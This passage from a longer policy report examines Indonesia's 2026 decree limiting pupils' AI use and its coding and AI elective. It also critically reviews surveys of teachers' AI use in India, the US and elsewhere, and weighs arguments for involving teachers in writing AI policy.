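- In the red zone students may not use AI at all. It covers daily tests, mid-semester and final examinations, and assignments that measure basic understanding.
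- The yellow zone allows limited use, for example to brainstorm an essay, if the student attaches a statement of integrity.
- In the green zone teachers encourage work with AI, such as critical analysis or making visuals for a presentation.

Schools can warn students who break the rules, lower their grade, give them a zero or call in their parents. Teachers may use AI to draft lesson plans and simplify difficult concepts. They have to check its output for invented facts and bias that doesn't suit the local culture, and they remain responsible for every teaching decision.

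Miroji's account is hard to reconcile with Pratikno's. The yellow zone lets a class 9 pupil ask a general chatbot for essay ideas if she declares it, but the coordinating minister's rule forbids this. This may be because the looser zones are meant for university students, whom the decree also covers, or for approved educational tools. Pratikno is the better authority on what the ministers meant, and a teacher who wants to be safe would follow him.

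The ministers' case for the decree is weaker than its rules. In Arab News' *Indonesia sets rules limiting use of AI for schoolchildren* (2026), Pratikno calls uncontrolled technology use a suspected trigger of teenagers' mental health problems and, in the same sentence, says the link is academically proven. He also says that dependence on digital tools weakens critical thinking. Both claims may be true, but the article cites no study. It also reports that Indonesian children have about 7.5 hours of screen time a day. A press release from Mu'ti's ministry gives 7 hours 32 minutes as the average time that Indonesians in general spend online. If these are the same statistic, the 7.5 hours is an average for the whole population rather than for children.

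The decree will be difficult to enforce because many pupils were already using AI chatbots to learn. Aninda (2026), in *Pelajar Indonesia Makin Sering Pakai AI untuk Belajar, Capai 53% Dalam Sepekan*, reports that 53 per cent of Indonesian pupils in PISA 2025, which tests fifteen-year-olds, used chatbots for this purpose at least once a week. They answered the survey before the decree existed. Teachers can keep chatbots out of examination rooms but have no reliable way to stop pupils from using them for homework.

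Schools also have rules on devices. Kemendikdasmen (2026) announced on 13 July that ministerial circular number 18 of 2026 limited gadget use during the school day. Mu'ti called this a restriction, not a ban. Heads are to adapt their school rules to local conditions, and teachers are to set an example in their own use. Two weeks later, Kemendikdasmen (2026) presented SMP Bumi Cendekia, a junior secondary school in Yogyakarta, as a model. Its pupils had gone back to playing football and reading books at break, while the school continued to use laptops, phones and AI.

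### How officials drafted the rules

The subject originated at the top of government. Vice President Gibran Rakabuming Raka announced it publicly, according to VOI's *Mendikdasmen*, and Mu'ti acknowledged that he had a mandate to bring coding into schools. InfoKomputer's *Pemerintah pastikan coding AI bakal jadi mata pelajaran pilihan SD SMP* quotes the argument that preceded his remark, that Indonesia must not lose to India and needs more experts in coding, AI and machine learning. This argument is about training future engineers and has little to do with English teachers' concerns.

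In November 2024 Mu'ti said that the subject would start in class 4. He pointed out that it wasn't entirely new, since some primary schools in Jakarta and even Aceh had already developed coding lessons, according to Antara's *AI dan coding bakal diajarkan mulai dari siswa kelas 4 SD*. The ministry then wrote its background paper and moved the start to class 5. After Mu'ti initialled the draft regulation, it went to the law ministry, which checks that new rules fit with existing ones. The check took until July.

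It is much less clear whom the ministry consulted. The outside parties Mu'ti mentioned to VOI were coding providers. He said there were very many of them and that he had worked with several on how to deliver the lessons. These providers know the subject, but they also have courses to sell, so their advice needs the same caution as advice from Cambridge.

Indonesia has organisations that could speak for teachers, including PGRI, the largest and oldest teachers' association, and P2G, a smaller group that campaigns on education policy. Neither appears in Antara's accounts of the background paper and the decree. News stories leave out a great deal, so this isn't evidence that the ministry ignored them or that they had no objections. But a teacher who relied on those accounts couldn't tell whether anyone had spoken for teachers.

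The ministry's teaching materials are more open. Fenti, Budiman and Aji's *Koding dan Kecerdasan Artifisial* (2025), the official teachers' guide for class 7, calls itself a living document and invites readers to send comments to the writers or to an e-mail address. This is consultation rather than co-design, and it comes late, after the hours, grades and content were fixed. Still, a teacher who finds that an exercise doesn't work can report it, and the guide lists its writers.

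Parliament's education commission supported the decree. Its chair, Hetifah Sjaifudian, called the limits on instant AI a proper anticipatory step in VOI's *Commission X of the DPR supports the SKB 7 Ministers*. Two weeks after the ministers signed the decree, a deputy chair, Kurniasih Mufidayati, asked for clear rules for schools and said that AI should assist pupils' thinking and not replace it, as RRI's *AI Should Be a Learning Aid, Lawmaker Urges Clear Rules for Schools* (2026) reports.

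The objections reported in the press came largely from academics and concerned young children. In May 2025 an academic, Wirid, told the website of Gadjah Mada University (UGM) in Yogyakarta that it would be "a disaster" simply to start teaching AI applications in primary schools. He wanted children to learn logic, ethics and digital literacy first, and feared that lessons in using ChatGPT would raise an "instant-minded generation". The ministry's background paper from March 2025 had already partly addressed his concerns, since it set out ordered thinking and ethics for primary pupils and used building blocks rather than chatbots. The later decree on instant AI moved policy closer to what he wanted.

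Another lecturer at the same university, Dedy Permadi, gave a similar warning in October 2026, after both policies were in force. CNN Indonesia's *Pakar UGM Wanti-wanti Bahaya AI untuk Anak SD* (2026) reports that he stressed the need for adults to accompany children who encounter AI, and for literacy to prevent harm. Rules cannot provide an adult's support, which in a primary school comes from the class teacher. Whether she can give it depends on her training.

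### Training for teachers

The ministry has trained teachers through its own online channel and outside firms, and it now wants universities to help. SINDOnews' *Kemendikdasmen Buka Akses Pelatihan AI dan Coding untuk Guru melalui Ruang GTK* (2026) reports that in July the ministry widened access to courses on coding and AI through Ruang GTK, the teachers' section of its education app. In Bali in October, Mu'ti asked rectors and lecturers to help raise the quality of teachers and said that much more training was needed.

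Technology firms can also help train teachers. The outline for an older course, *Pelatihan Pengenalan AI untuk Tenaga Pendidik SD dan SMP*, lists the coding company Kodekiddo as the training partner. The course introduced primary and junior secondary teachers to AI under a communications ministry programme. It took 40 lesson hours over five days, on Zoom and a learning platform, and ended with an electronic certificate. This was far more training than the single webinar that India's board offered in April, but eight lesson hours a day online is a hard way to learn programming.

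The ministry's 25 per cent is a share of schools, and a school can offer the subject without a trained teacher, so the figure isn't enough to work out the share of teachers reached. The number of teachers a school needs can be worked out from the usual full teaching load in Indonesia, which is 24 lessons a week. At two lessons a week per class, a junior secondary school with four classes in each of its three years would need 24 lessons of coding and AI if every class took it, which is one full-time teacher. A small primary school with one class 5 and one class 6 would need four lessons. That is too few to hire a specialist for, so the class teacher has to take them on along with almost everything else. Training for primary schools therefore has to suit a great many teachers who never meant to teach computing.

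### What a school without computers can do

From the start, Mu'ti responded to worries about equipment by saying the subject would be optional. He said in Antara's *Mendikdasmen AI dan coding mata pelajaran pilihan bukan wajib* that not every school would teach it because not every school had the infrastructure. He told InfoKomputer that the lessons needed advanced equipment and a good internet connection. His ministry also said that primary teachers could teach the subject with or without computer applications, according to Antara's *Kemendikdasmen mata pelajaran coding di tingkat SD tidak akan rumit*.

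The second answer is better, but it works only for younger pupils. A teacher in a village without reliable electricity can run the marching exercise and discuss what AI is, but she can't teach 135 hours of coding and AI to class 11 with building blocks.

Schools with some equipment fall between those extremes. If a class 7 of 32 pupils takes turns on eight working laptops, each pupil gets ten minutes at a keyboard in a 40-minute lesson, or 12 of the 48 hours timetabled for the year. Working in pairs would double that. Power cuts, lost connections and laptops that the district has no money to repair reduce the time further. Both schools would count equally in the minister's 25 per cent.

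Because the subject is optional, poorly equipped schools do not have to pretend to teach it. However, it also means that what children learn depends on their school's equipment. Pupils at a well-equipped city school can choose whether to take the subject, while pupils on an island with weak internet probably cannot. Junior secondary pupils at least have informatics, a compulsory subject with as many classroom lessons as the elective, although it also needs computers.

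The decree may unintentionally widen the gap. Pupils are not allowed to use general chatbots, which are often free and run on a cheap phone. The educational tools that remain legal may need a licence that the district has to pay for. Teachers with the worst connections will also find it hardest to take part in training delivered through an app.

The government is developing at least one example of good practice. CNN Indonesia's *SDN Adisutjipto 2 Yogyakarta Disiapkan Jadi Sekolah Model AI* (2026) reports that a state primary school is becoming a model for coding, AI and "deep learning" (here a teaching approach, not the technique behind chatbots). Like SMP Bumi Cendekia, the school is in Yogyakarta, a university city on Java. The ministry would learn more about the other 75 per cent from a model school on a remote island, with the electricity and teachers that such schools usually have.

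### Indonesia and the Cambridge recommendations

Indonesia is ahead of India on safeguards. It has a national decree on AI tools, with duties for teachers and, if Miroji is right, sanctions for pupils. But ministers drew up these rules to keep AI away from existing examinations, whereas Cambridge recommends changing the examinations. A red zone around a test keeps AI out of the test, but it doesn't address essays written at home, where an English teacher's marks are most likely to be wrong.

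The elective has a strand on AI literacy and ethics that includes a critical attitude to AI, which is close to Cambridge's wording on critical AI literacy, but most schools don't teach the elective. The ban on instant AI also leaves pupils with no chatbot answers of their own to check. Teachers can get round this because they are allowed to use AI themselves. An English teacher, for example, can print a chatbot's essay and have the class look for its errors, which needs one internet connection and a photocopier.

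Teachers keep some autonomy, since they make the final decision on AI output and their heads can adapt the rules on devices. But they can no longer decide that a general chatbot would suit a particular class. The minister agrees with Cambridge that there has to be much more professional learning. Fair access is the weakest point, because a subject that depends on a school's resources will favour better-resourced schools.

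Teachers' involvement is the hardest part to judge. They can comment on the guidebooks, and some may have helped to write the background paper or the decree. The official accounts contain no sign that teachers have a role in choosing tools or in evaluating the subject after its first year. The decree has relieved them of only part of the burden that The Jakarta Post described. An English teacher now knows that pupils may not use a chatbot in the final examination, but she still has to decide whether the app on their phones is an educational tool.

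## What surveys of teachers show

The Cambridge report of October 2026 describes teachers who try AI without clear guidance and want more training. Surveys mostly support this description. They are much less reliable on how many teachers use AI, because several organisations' results came only from teachers who chose to answer a questionnaire about AI.

### English teachers in 2023

Cambridge had asked English teachers similar questions three years earlier. In July and August 2023, eight or nine months after ChatGPT came out, researchers from Cambridge and the University of Bedfordshire sent a 27-question online survey to language teachers around the world. According to *Exploring the Impact of Generative AI on Language Education*, 386 teachers from 70 countries completed it, and nine took part in online focus groups. The researchers don't say how many people received the survey or how they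 found the recipients.

Five or six answers per country are too few to show what English teachers in any one country think. About a third of the teachers taught adults, and some 63 per cent worked in private institutions. The large private share affects the results, because private school teachers were more positive on several questions, including whether GenAI gave them new ideas and made their jobs more satisfying.

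Of these teachers, 71 per cent used GenAI in their work, and 40 per cent used it at least once a week. They mostly used it to prepare lessons, asking for reading texts with comprehension questions, ideas for speaking exercises, summaries of long articles and easier versions of a test for pupils who needed them. A head of English in Argentina compared it to "a team member you can count on even on a Sunday afternoon".

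About a fifth of the teachers had come across cheating or plagiarism, and 9 per cent mentioned unequal access to technology. Others wrote that pupils looked for answers on ChatGPT instead of thinking, that it invented citations, and that it produced texts harder than they had asked for. The paper gives no percentage for teachers worried about critical thinking, a concern central to the 2026 report.

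Half of the teachers said their training needs on GenAI were unmet. Nearly three-quarters thought they needed at least a few days of training a year, including a quarter who wanted it every month. They asked for help with writing prompts, using tools that make audio and video, fitting GenAI into lessons, and teaching pupils to use it honestly. A state school teacher in Romania had seen plenty of official training but none on teaching English with GenAI.

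The results on school rules are harder to interpret. Asked about their institution's policy, 36 per cent of teachers didn't know whether it had one. Another 34 per cent said that teachers were allowed to use GenAI, and 5 per cent said that they were not. For students, 15 per cent said that use was allowed and 9 per cent that it was not. These shares add up to 99 per cent, which suggests that each teacher could give only one answer. If so, teachers whose schools allowed GenAI for everyone had to choose between two correct answers, and the true share of schools that allowed it for teachers was probably higher than 34 per cent.

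Cambridge sells training, so it has an interest in the results, and the paper ends by recommending Cambridge's own framework for teachers' digital skills. But self-selection is a more likely source of bias. Eighty-five per cent of respondents said they were enthusiastic about learning more, but they had all volunteered to answer 27 questions on the subject and were probably more interested in it than other teachers.

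The 71 per cent would have been unusually high for teachers in general at that time. RAND, an American research institute with a standing panel of teachers, found that nearly one in five US teachers used AI that autumn. The gap is a good reason not to quote 71 per cent as a figure for the whole profession, but it doesn't measure Cambridge's error, because the two groups differ in country, subject and how researchers recruited them.

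An older survey of English teachers has a different problem, in that it is unclear what they understood by AI. For the British Council's *Artificial intelligence and English language teaching*, researchers surveyed 1,348 teachers in 118 countries and territories. The researchers counted language apps, speech recognition and automated grading as AI, along with chatbots. While 24 per cent of teachers said they used no AI tools, only 18 per cent said they used AI for none of the tasks on a list. Unless different teachers answered the two questions, some who said they used no AI tools also reported using AI for a task. Many also felt they hadn't had enough training. The British Council teaches English and supports teachers, so it has much the same interest in that finding as Cambridge.

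### Four surveys of Indian teachers

The most careful survey of Indian teachers is Central Square Foundation's *Bharat Survey for EdTech 2025* (2026), although two others attracted more attention later in the year. Free Press Journal's *India's AI Education Push Faces Readiness Gap* covers one by QS I-GAUGE, which rates schools and colleges. The New Indian Express' *72 per cent of Karnataka government school teachers positive about AI* (2026) covers the other, by an organisation called JanAI. CIO&Leader's *Over 70% of Indian Teachers Now Use AI Tools, But Misconceptions Persist* reports on an older survey by the Centre for Teacher Accreditation (CENTA), a professional platform for teachers.

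| Organisation | Date | Teachers | How they came to answer | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Square Foundation | July 2025 to January 2026 | 2,500 in ten states | Random choice, interviews in person | Google's charity, Google.org, supported it |
| QS I-GAUGE | Published August 2026 | 1,209 at 71 schools | Volunteers | Rates schools and holds an AI summit for them |
| JanAI | Published September 2026 | 797 in government schools in four states | Press report doesn't say | Plans its own training |
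| CENTA | Published August 2025 | Over 5,000 | Press reports don't say | Accredits teachers |

Central Square's interviewers travelled to villages and city wards in states from Gujarat to Mizoram. In each place they picked one school at random, and a computer then chose up to two teachers. A teacher with no interest in AI was therefore as likely to be picked as a colleague who used it every day, which isn't true of a survey shared as a link.

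Of the 2,500 teachers, 1,118 used GenAI for their work, or about 45 per cent. The foundation's headline figure is 51 per cent because it counts only teachers who already used some technology for teaching. Most users were regular ones, and 61 per cent of them used GenAI every day. Among teachers who used technology, 51 per cent of those in government schools used GenAI, compared with 40 per cent in private schools, which is the opposite of what Cambridge's sample would suggest.

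Many teachers misunderstood the tools they were using. Among teachers who knew that GenAI could help with teaching, 46 per cent said they understood how it worked. Half of that group thought it was a kind of search engine, and over a third thought it copied and repeated information from the internet. A teacher who believes this will probably look for errors in the wrong place, and may trust a quotation because she assumes the chatbot found it somewhere.

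About half of the teachers who used technology had attended training on it in the past year, mostly on basic skills such as e-mail, but no more than 12 per cent had attended any on AI tools. Some 13 per cent used the app for NISHTHA, the national training programme. Of those who used GenAI, 24 per cent had heard about it from their students and 14 per cent from a government campaign. The interviews ended before India launched its AI curriculum in April 2026, so these figures are best treated as a baseline for measuring the training that followed.

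This survey has weaknesses too. It took 250 teachers from each state, so Mizoram, with about a million people, contributed as many as Uttar Pradesh, with well over 200 million. The foundation adjusted its household results for population but describes no such adjustment for the teachers. Choosing at most two teachers per school also gave those in small schools a better chance of selection than those in large ones. Google, whose charity supported the work, makes a chatbot. The finding most favourable to Google is that 80 per cent of GenAI-using teachers saw better results in their pupils, but this figure is based on the impressions of people who had already decided the tool was worth using.

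### Rules, worries and pupils' data

The most policy-relevant finding in QS I-GAUGE's survey is that 91 per cent of teachers think schools must set clear boundaries for pupils' use of AI in academic work. India's national board has announced no such rules, so the figure probably reflects strong unmet demand. But the question is easy to agree with, since hardly any teacher would tell a researcher that the boundaries should be unclear. A harder question, such as whether pupils may use a chatbot to plan an essay, would have divided teachers and been more useful to a ministry.

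The same survey is the source of the claim that only 13 per cent of Indian schools have advanced, system-wide integration of AI. India has about 1.5 million schools, so 13 per cent would be nearly 200,000. That is hard to believe when, in Central Square's survey, 40 per cent of teachers who had devices at school complained of unreliable internet. According to EducationWorld's *QS I-GAUGE launches nationwide AI adoption survey for educators*, teachers across the country could open the ten-minute questionnaire through a public link. Schools that shared the link with their teachers were probably more interested in AI than most.

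The 13 per cent is more likely a share of teachers than of schools. QS I-GAUGE put 5 per cent at the pilot stage, but three of the 71 schools would round to 4 per cent and four would round to 6. If the percentages count teachers, of whom there were 17 per school on average, colleagues at the same school could have reported different stages, and schools with more responses counted for more.

In the same survey, 86 per cent of teachers said their schools were ready to offer structured professional development. This is hard to reconcile with Central Square's figures on training, unless the volunteers came from unusually well-organised schools or "ready to offer" meant very little. QS I-GAUGE has its own reasons to keep school leaders interested in AI. Its *AI integration in school education* (2026) is dated 18 August, two days before the start of its *National Summit on AI in Indian Education*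 in Gandhinagar.

JanAI's sample is closer to the teachers a ministry employs. It surveyed 797 government school teachers in Karnataka, Uttar Pradesh, Jharkhand and Maharashtra, though the headline is about Karnataka. Across the four states, 72 per cent felt positive about AI in education, but only 26 per cent used it regularly. Many worked in schools with no computer room and used their own phones.

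JanAI found that 86 per cent of teachers who said AI made them more effective feared that students would come to depend on it too much, compared with 64 per cent of all teachers surveyed. Since the 64 per cent includes the first group, the gap between that group and the other teachers must be wider than 22 points. JanAI concludes that teachers see AI as useful to themselves but risky for students who have no guidance. This is plausible, because teachers who have used a chatbot to write worksheets know how tempting it is to rely on one. Another explanation is that some people agree with most survey statements, whether hopeful or fearful.

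For anyone writing rules, the most useful result is that more than half of the teachers who used AI tools said they had at some point entered a pupil's name, marks or photograph. The real share may be higher, because people tend to under-report things they suspect they shouldn't do. Teachers who were confident about protecting privacy did not necessarily behave more safely. Teachers said that school rules, state policy, training and a particular person to call when something goes wrong would help them use AI responsibly, and they need this help to protect pupils' privacy.

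### How willing volunteers inflate a figure

CENTA found in 2025 that over 70 per cent of Indian teachers used AI tools. Central Square, which began its interviews around the time CENTA published its results, found that 45 per cent did. AI use was rising, so the later survey should have found the higher figure.

Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 teachers use AI, and an organisation sends all 1,000 a survey about it. The users are more interested in the subject, so 30 per cent of them reply, compared with 10 per cent of the non-users. That makes 120 replies from users and 60 from non-users, so the organisation reports that 67 per cent of teachers use AI, when the true figure is 40 per cent. At the same response rates, sending the survey to 100,000 teachers would bring in 18,000 replies but still give a figure of 67 per cent.

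The size of the error depends on how much more likely users are to answer than non-users. In the example, there are two users for every three non-users, and users are three times as likely to reply, so users send two replies for every one from a non-user. In India, this effect alone would raise Central Square's 45 per cent to CENTA's 70 per cent if users were just under three times as likely to answer as non-users. That is quite possible on a platform that teachers use to advance their careers. CENTA may also have worded its question differently or reached more teachers in cities, which could explain part of the gap.

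EdTech Hub's *What teachers are telling us about AI in education* (2025) found that 82 per cent of respondents reported using AI in their teaching or their school, and half said they tried new AI tools as soon as they heard of them. Few staff rooms have so many early adopters, which suggests that the teachers who volunteered for the survey were keener on AI than most. South First's *70% of Indian teachers using AI in classrooms, CENTA survey reveals* (2025) reports that 67 per cent of the teachers surveyed rated their AI skills above average, while 57 per cent could spot a basic misconception about AI.

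Surveys of volunteers are still useful for finding out what can go wrong, or what kinds of help teachers want. If the keenest teachers in a country say they lack training, the others are unlikely to have had more.

### Indonesia and the international figures

The figures in circulation for Indonesia cover students or schools, not teachers. Constantin (2026), in *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear*, reports that 95 per cent of Indonesian university students in a 2025 survey used GenAI, the highest share among the countries she lists. The PISA result covers fifteen-year-olds who learn with chatbots, and the minister's 25 per cent is a share of schools. These figures cannot replace a survey of teachers, since a student who uses a chatbot every day may well have a teacher who has never used one.

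The Indonesian case is weaker than the Indian one because the press stories about the Cambridge report don't give the number of teachers who have had to work out good use of AI for themselves. The ministry could fairly easily copy Central Square's method of choosing schools at random and sending interviewers. It could also ask more specific questions than whether teachers want guidance, such as whether they know of the March decree and can tell which apps on a pupil's phone it allows.

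The OECD's 2024 Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS) was much larger than the other surveys. It sampled about 280,000 teachers and school leaders in 17,000 lower secondary schools across 55 education systems (OECD, 2025). Neither India nor Indonesia appears to have been among them, so the results show what is normal elsewhere and can't be applied directly to either country.

Teachers' use of AI varies widely between countries. *Using Artificial Intelligence*, from Education International, a worldwide federation of teachers' unions, reports that the share of teachers using AI ranges from 14 per cent in France to 75 per cent in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It puts the OECD figure at about 41 per cent, while School News' *New Zealand teachers use AI more than most OECD countries* puts the OECD average at 36 per cent from the same survey, TALIS. The two probably average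 over different sets of countries or teachers. Both figures date from 2024, and TALIS defined AI broadly enough to include software that makes predictions or suggests decisions. In the United States, use more than doubled in about a year. Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) cites a RAND survey from spring 2025 in which 53 per cent of English, maths and science teachers used AI, up by more than 25 percentage points from the year before.

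OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024* reports that teachers in Singapore and the Emirates were also the most likely to have had training in AI. Training may lead to use, but a teacher who already uses AI is more likely to sign up for a course, and a government that is keen on AI tends to buy both the tools and the training. A survey taken at a single point in time can't separate these explanations.

TALIS also covers how teachers think others regard them, which is closer to the question of influence. International Education News' *High satisfaction, high demands, and changing demographics* (2025) reports that about two in three teachers feel valued by parents. OECD's *TALIS 2024 Insights and Interpretations* (2025) reports that over 70 per cent feel valued by society in Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan, and over 92 per cent in Viet Nam. However, teachers can feel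 valued without officials ever consulting them on matters such as textbooks.

### Six per cent, and other figures on clear rules

Only 6 per cent of US teachers find their school's AI policy clear, according to a widely quoted statistic that shouldn't be used for India or Indonesia. It comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compendium from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The report took the figure from a teacher survey that it doesn't name.

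The index also words the 6 per cent figure in two ways. According to the chapter's highlights, half of American middle and high schools have AI policies and 6 per cent of teachers say those policies are clear. In the body of the chapter, teachers say that only 6 per cent of their schools have "clear, comprehensive policies". Constantin's article treats the figure as a share of the teachers whose schools have a policy. If 50 out of 100 teachers work in such schools, three find the policy clear on that reading, compared with six if the figure is a share of all teachers. The word "comprehensive" matters more, because a school whose only rule is that pupils must declare any use of AI has a clear policy but not a comprehensive one.

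Other American surveys, with better-documented methods or less demanding wording, give higher figures. In a 2025 survey by the teachers' organisation Educators for Excellence (2025), just under a quarter of respondents called their school's policy "very clear". *Schools' AI Policies Are Still Not Clear to Teachers and Students* (Langreo, 2025) reports a December 2024 survey of 990 teachers, principals and district administrators by the trade paper Education Week. Sixty per cent disagreed that their district had made its AI policies clear to them, so up to 40 per cent thought it had, at least to some extent.

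The best of these surveys is by the polling company Gallup, for the Walton Family Foundation, a large funder of school reform. It surveyed 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026, from a panel recruited at random. Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 18 per cent had received formal guidance from administrators on using AI in their work. Another 48 per cent had only informal guidance, such as a conversation, and 34 per cent had none. On marking and feedback, where a mistake can lower a pupil's grade, 58 per cent had no guidance. Most teachers who did get guidance said it neither encouraged nor discouraged their use of AI.

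The 6 per cent figure is probably too low, but all of these surveys support the general complaint. In Project Tomorrow's *Students Have Outpaced Adults in AI Adoption* (2026), 69 per cent of American teachers said clear guidelines on AI should be a top priority for school and district leaders, and only 15 per cent said they received adequate training on it.

Langreo quotes educators whose comments suggest why schools are slow to set rules. A technology coach in Virginia said that schools feared getting a policy wrong or setting a precedent they would have to revise. A principal in California had no full policy and saw no confusion, because only a couple of her teachers used AI often and the rest had other priorities. She may be right about her own school, and a ministry that reads only the percentages could easily impose a long document on schools like hers that have no use for it yet.

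### Wanting rules and wanting to write them

Teachers' demand for rules and training is well established, at least in India and the United States. Surveys have found it among volunteers and in properly drawn samples, and among teachers who like AI as well as those who worry about it. Some of these surveys had sponsors with something to sell, but organisations that offer no courses have found the same demand.

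Teachers who ask for clear boundaries may not want to write the rules themselves, and might be happy for a head or a minister to do it. Indonesia's decree gave teachers a set of limits that they had no visible part in drafting, and some of them may have been relieved. Cambridge's 27 survey questions in 2023 covered familiarity with GenAI, its benefits and problems, training, institutional policies and attitudes. The researchers did not list teachers' own part in making policy among these areas, though it became the first principle of the 2026 report.

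Surveys are even weaker evidence of whether involving teachers would make policies better or help pupils learn. To find out, researchers would have to compare places where teachers helped write the rules with similar places where they didn't, and measure something other than teachers' opinions. Even that comparison could mislead, because heads who consult their staff about AI probably run their schools well in other ways too.

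Repeating the survey could help show whether teachers are more likely to follow rules they helped write. JanAI plans to survey the same population of teachers every quarter and add more states. If one state introduced rules on pupils' data that its teachers had helped write, and another issued rules without teachers' help, JanAI could compare how many teachers in each state still typed children's names into chatbots. With about 200 teachers per state, the survey could reliably detect only a large difference.

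## Arguments and case studies on teachers helping to make AI policy

The case for involving teachers in writing AI policy rests on arguments and a few examples, because surveys can't show whether their involvement improves the policies. Some of the arguments are predictions that a trial could disprove, such as that a tool will suit classrooms better if teachers helped to develop it. Others are about fairness or what kind of job teaching should be, which trials can't settle.

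### Reasons to involve teachers

The most familiar argument is that teachers know what happens in classrooms and officials mostly don't. The International Task Force on Teachers for Education 2030, an alliance of governments and education organisations, makes a version of this argument in *Promoting and protecting teacher agency in the age of artificial intelligence*. It warns against systems that put standard AI procedures ahead of a teacher's creativity, judgement and knowledge of her own setting.

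The Scottish teachers' union EIS and eight other British unions take the argument further in *An urgent call for educator voice in AI and EdTech*, a joint statement they signed on 14 January 2026. They want teachers to help decide which problems need solving and whether technology is the right way to solve them. This is a bigger request than a chance to comment on a chatbot, because teachers could decide that a school needs another teacher instead.

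The argument is clearly right about practical matters, such as how many pupils can share a tablet, but it is weaker on whether a tool improves learning. A teacher can see that her class enjoys practising English with a chatbot, but she can't tell how much English the pupils would have learned without it.

A second argument is that teachers are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Rules on homework depend on teachers' cooperation, since no inspector can watch every assignment. In *Shiksha Copilot*, a study of a lesson-planning tool in India, Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2025) make a related prediction that "collective ownership" will follow if teachers and local training staff adapt the tool's content together. There is also some evidence of how teachers respond to rules they didn't help to write. In *An AI Policy Isn't a Playbook*, a report from Harvard's Center for Digital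 Thriving, Tench, Weinstein and colleagues found that some American educators felt limited by their school's AI policy, whether it encouraged AI or restricted it. But teachers who feel limited by a rule may still follow it, and they may also dislike rules that their own colleagues wrote.

The argument from fairness is that teachers should have a say in the rules they have to follow, even if the rules would be just as good without their input. The unions appeal to this when they ask for "genuine representation and decision-making power". The argument is strong, but it also applies to pupils, who have to follow the same rules. A pupil who gets a zero for using a chatbot has more at stake than the teacher who gives it.

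The Teacher Task Force is most concerned with professional judgement. It fears that teachers who hand over lesson planning and feedback to AI will lose those skills, and that employers will use data from AI systems to punish teachers instead of helping them. Teachers who help choose a system can object to such features before anyone signs a contract. However, taking part doesn't fully protect a teacher's judgement. If most of her colleagues vote for a mandatory automated marking system, she can't use her own judgement in marking unless she also has a right to overrule the system's marks.

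### What the unions and the Task Force want

The nine unions represent school leaders, support staff and university lecturers as well as teachers. The TUC, the federation of British unions, supports their statement. At national level, the unions ask for early and continuing consultation and direct input into laws and regulations. In schools and colleges, they want staff to have the time, support and authority to choose or reject tools, including through collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates with an employer for its members. They also want teachers to be able to pause or end the use of a tool when there are strong concerns.

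Those last powers go well beyond the "contribution" that press reports attribute to Cambridge. Officials can consult teachers without changing their plans, but an employer who needs the union's agreement usually has to make concessions to get it.

The Teacher Task Force asks governments to protect teachers' skills, set ethical standards, and make sure that teachers understand how AI systems reach decisions, but none of its seven recommendations would give teachers a vote or a veto. It consulted on its own paper through written surveys, comments on a draft, a workshop and an online session. It describes the participants only as "actors from different backgrounds", so it is unclear how many were working teachers.

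Both bodies have a stake in the matter, much as Cambridge does in training. Unions exist to defend their members' jobs and conditions, and bargaining over AI would give them more influence, but their claims about classrooms may still be right.

### Can consultation keep up?

A minister is most likely to object that consulting teachers takes too long. If officials spend a year asking teachers about a chatbot, its maker will have replaced it before they finish. Some people in England want the government to move much faster. *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report* (Lucas, 2026) covers a proposal to create a rapid response unit on AI in education and have Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, downgrade schools with weak AI strategies. Downgrading schools could easily backfire, since a head who fears an inspection has good reason to download another school's policy instead of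 spending a term discussing one with staff.

The Department for Education's *Evidence-informed policymaking and fast-changing technology* (2026), published in the same week of September, gives a more careful answer. It sets out eight principles for cases where technology changes faster than research can reach firm conclusions. A working group of the department's Science Advisory Council wrote it, and the council's chair, the physicist Athene Donald, explains the approach in *AI and Inequalities in Schools* (2026). Under the framework, officials should combine different sources of evidence, consider the limits of each and revise their view as new findings arrive, a process it calls "Bayesian Evidence Accumulation".

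Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a chatbot helps pupils learn English. Teachers in twenty schools try it for a month and like it. The ministry judges that such reports are twice as likely if the chatbot helps as if it doesn't, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and the chance to 67 per cent. That might justify a trial in more schools. A year later, a controlled trial finds no gain. If that result is four times as likely when the chatbot doesn't help as when it does, the odds fall to 1:2, and the chance to 33 per cent. The ministry should then probably stop paying for it.

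In this example, the ministry gets its first evidence from teachers' reports, which arrive in a month, long before the trial ends. This answers much of the objection. But the reports count for less than the trial, because teachers may like a tool that saves them work whether or not pupils learn from it. Donald's account of the principles is also about how to weigh evidence, and leaves open who should weigh it. A ministry could use teachers' reports in this way and still make every decision itself.

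Another way to save time is to test tools in schools while developers are still changing them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Generation Ready* proposes a permanent network of schools, developers and researchers that would run trials in short cycles. The Department for Education has a smaller version for AI tutoring, in which eight companies and their partner schools are to revise products quickly and repeatedly. In *AI needs to fit around how teachers work* (2026), John Roberts, chief executive of Oak National Academy, writes that Oak, which provides lesson materials for schools in England, launched its lesson assistant, Aila, on a separate "labs" website in 2024 to make clear that it was an experiment.

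All of these are quick ways to involve teachers in making tools. Unlike tools, many rules don't need to change when the technology does. A rule against typing a pupil's name into a public chatbot, for example, will still make sense after the next model comes out. A ministry could take six months to consult teachers on a few such rules and leave the list of approved products to a small group that meets monthly.

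### Teachers who have hardly used AI

Asking teachers to write rules for AI may seem odd when they know little about it. Donald cites a Royal Society survey in which only 14 per cent of teachers were confident in all three parts of AI literacy: how AI works, how to use it safely, and how to think critically about its effects on society. She adds that around 42 per cent of teachers in schools with many poorer pupils said teaching often left out AI literacy altogether, compared with 33 per cent in schools with few.

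Inexperience with AI matters less for some questions than others. A teacher doesn't need to know how a language model works to say that her pupils have one phone between four. People also learn quickly once they have a tool to try. In the Indian study, over 43 per cent of teachers had never used ChatGPT before they received a lesson-planning tool based on similar technology. A few months later the figure was about 11 per cent, although some teachers would no doubt have tried ChatGPT anyway.

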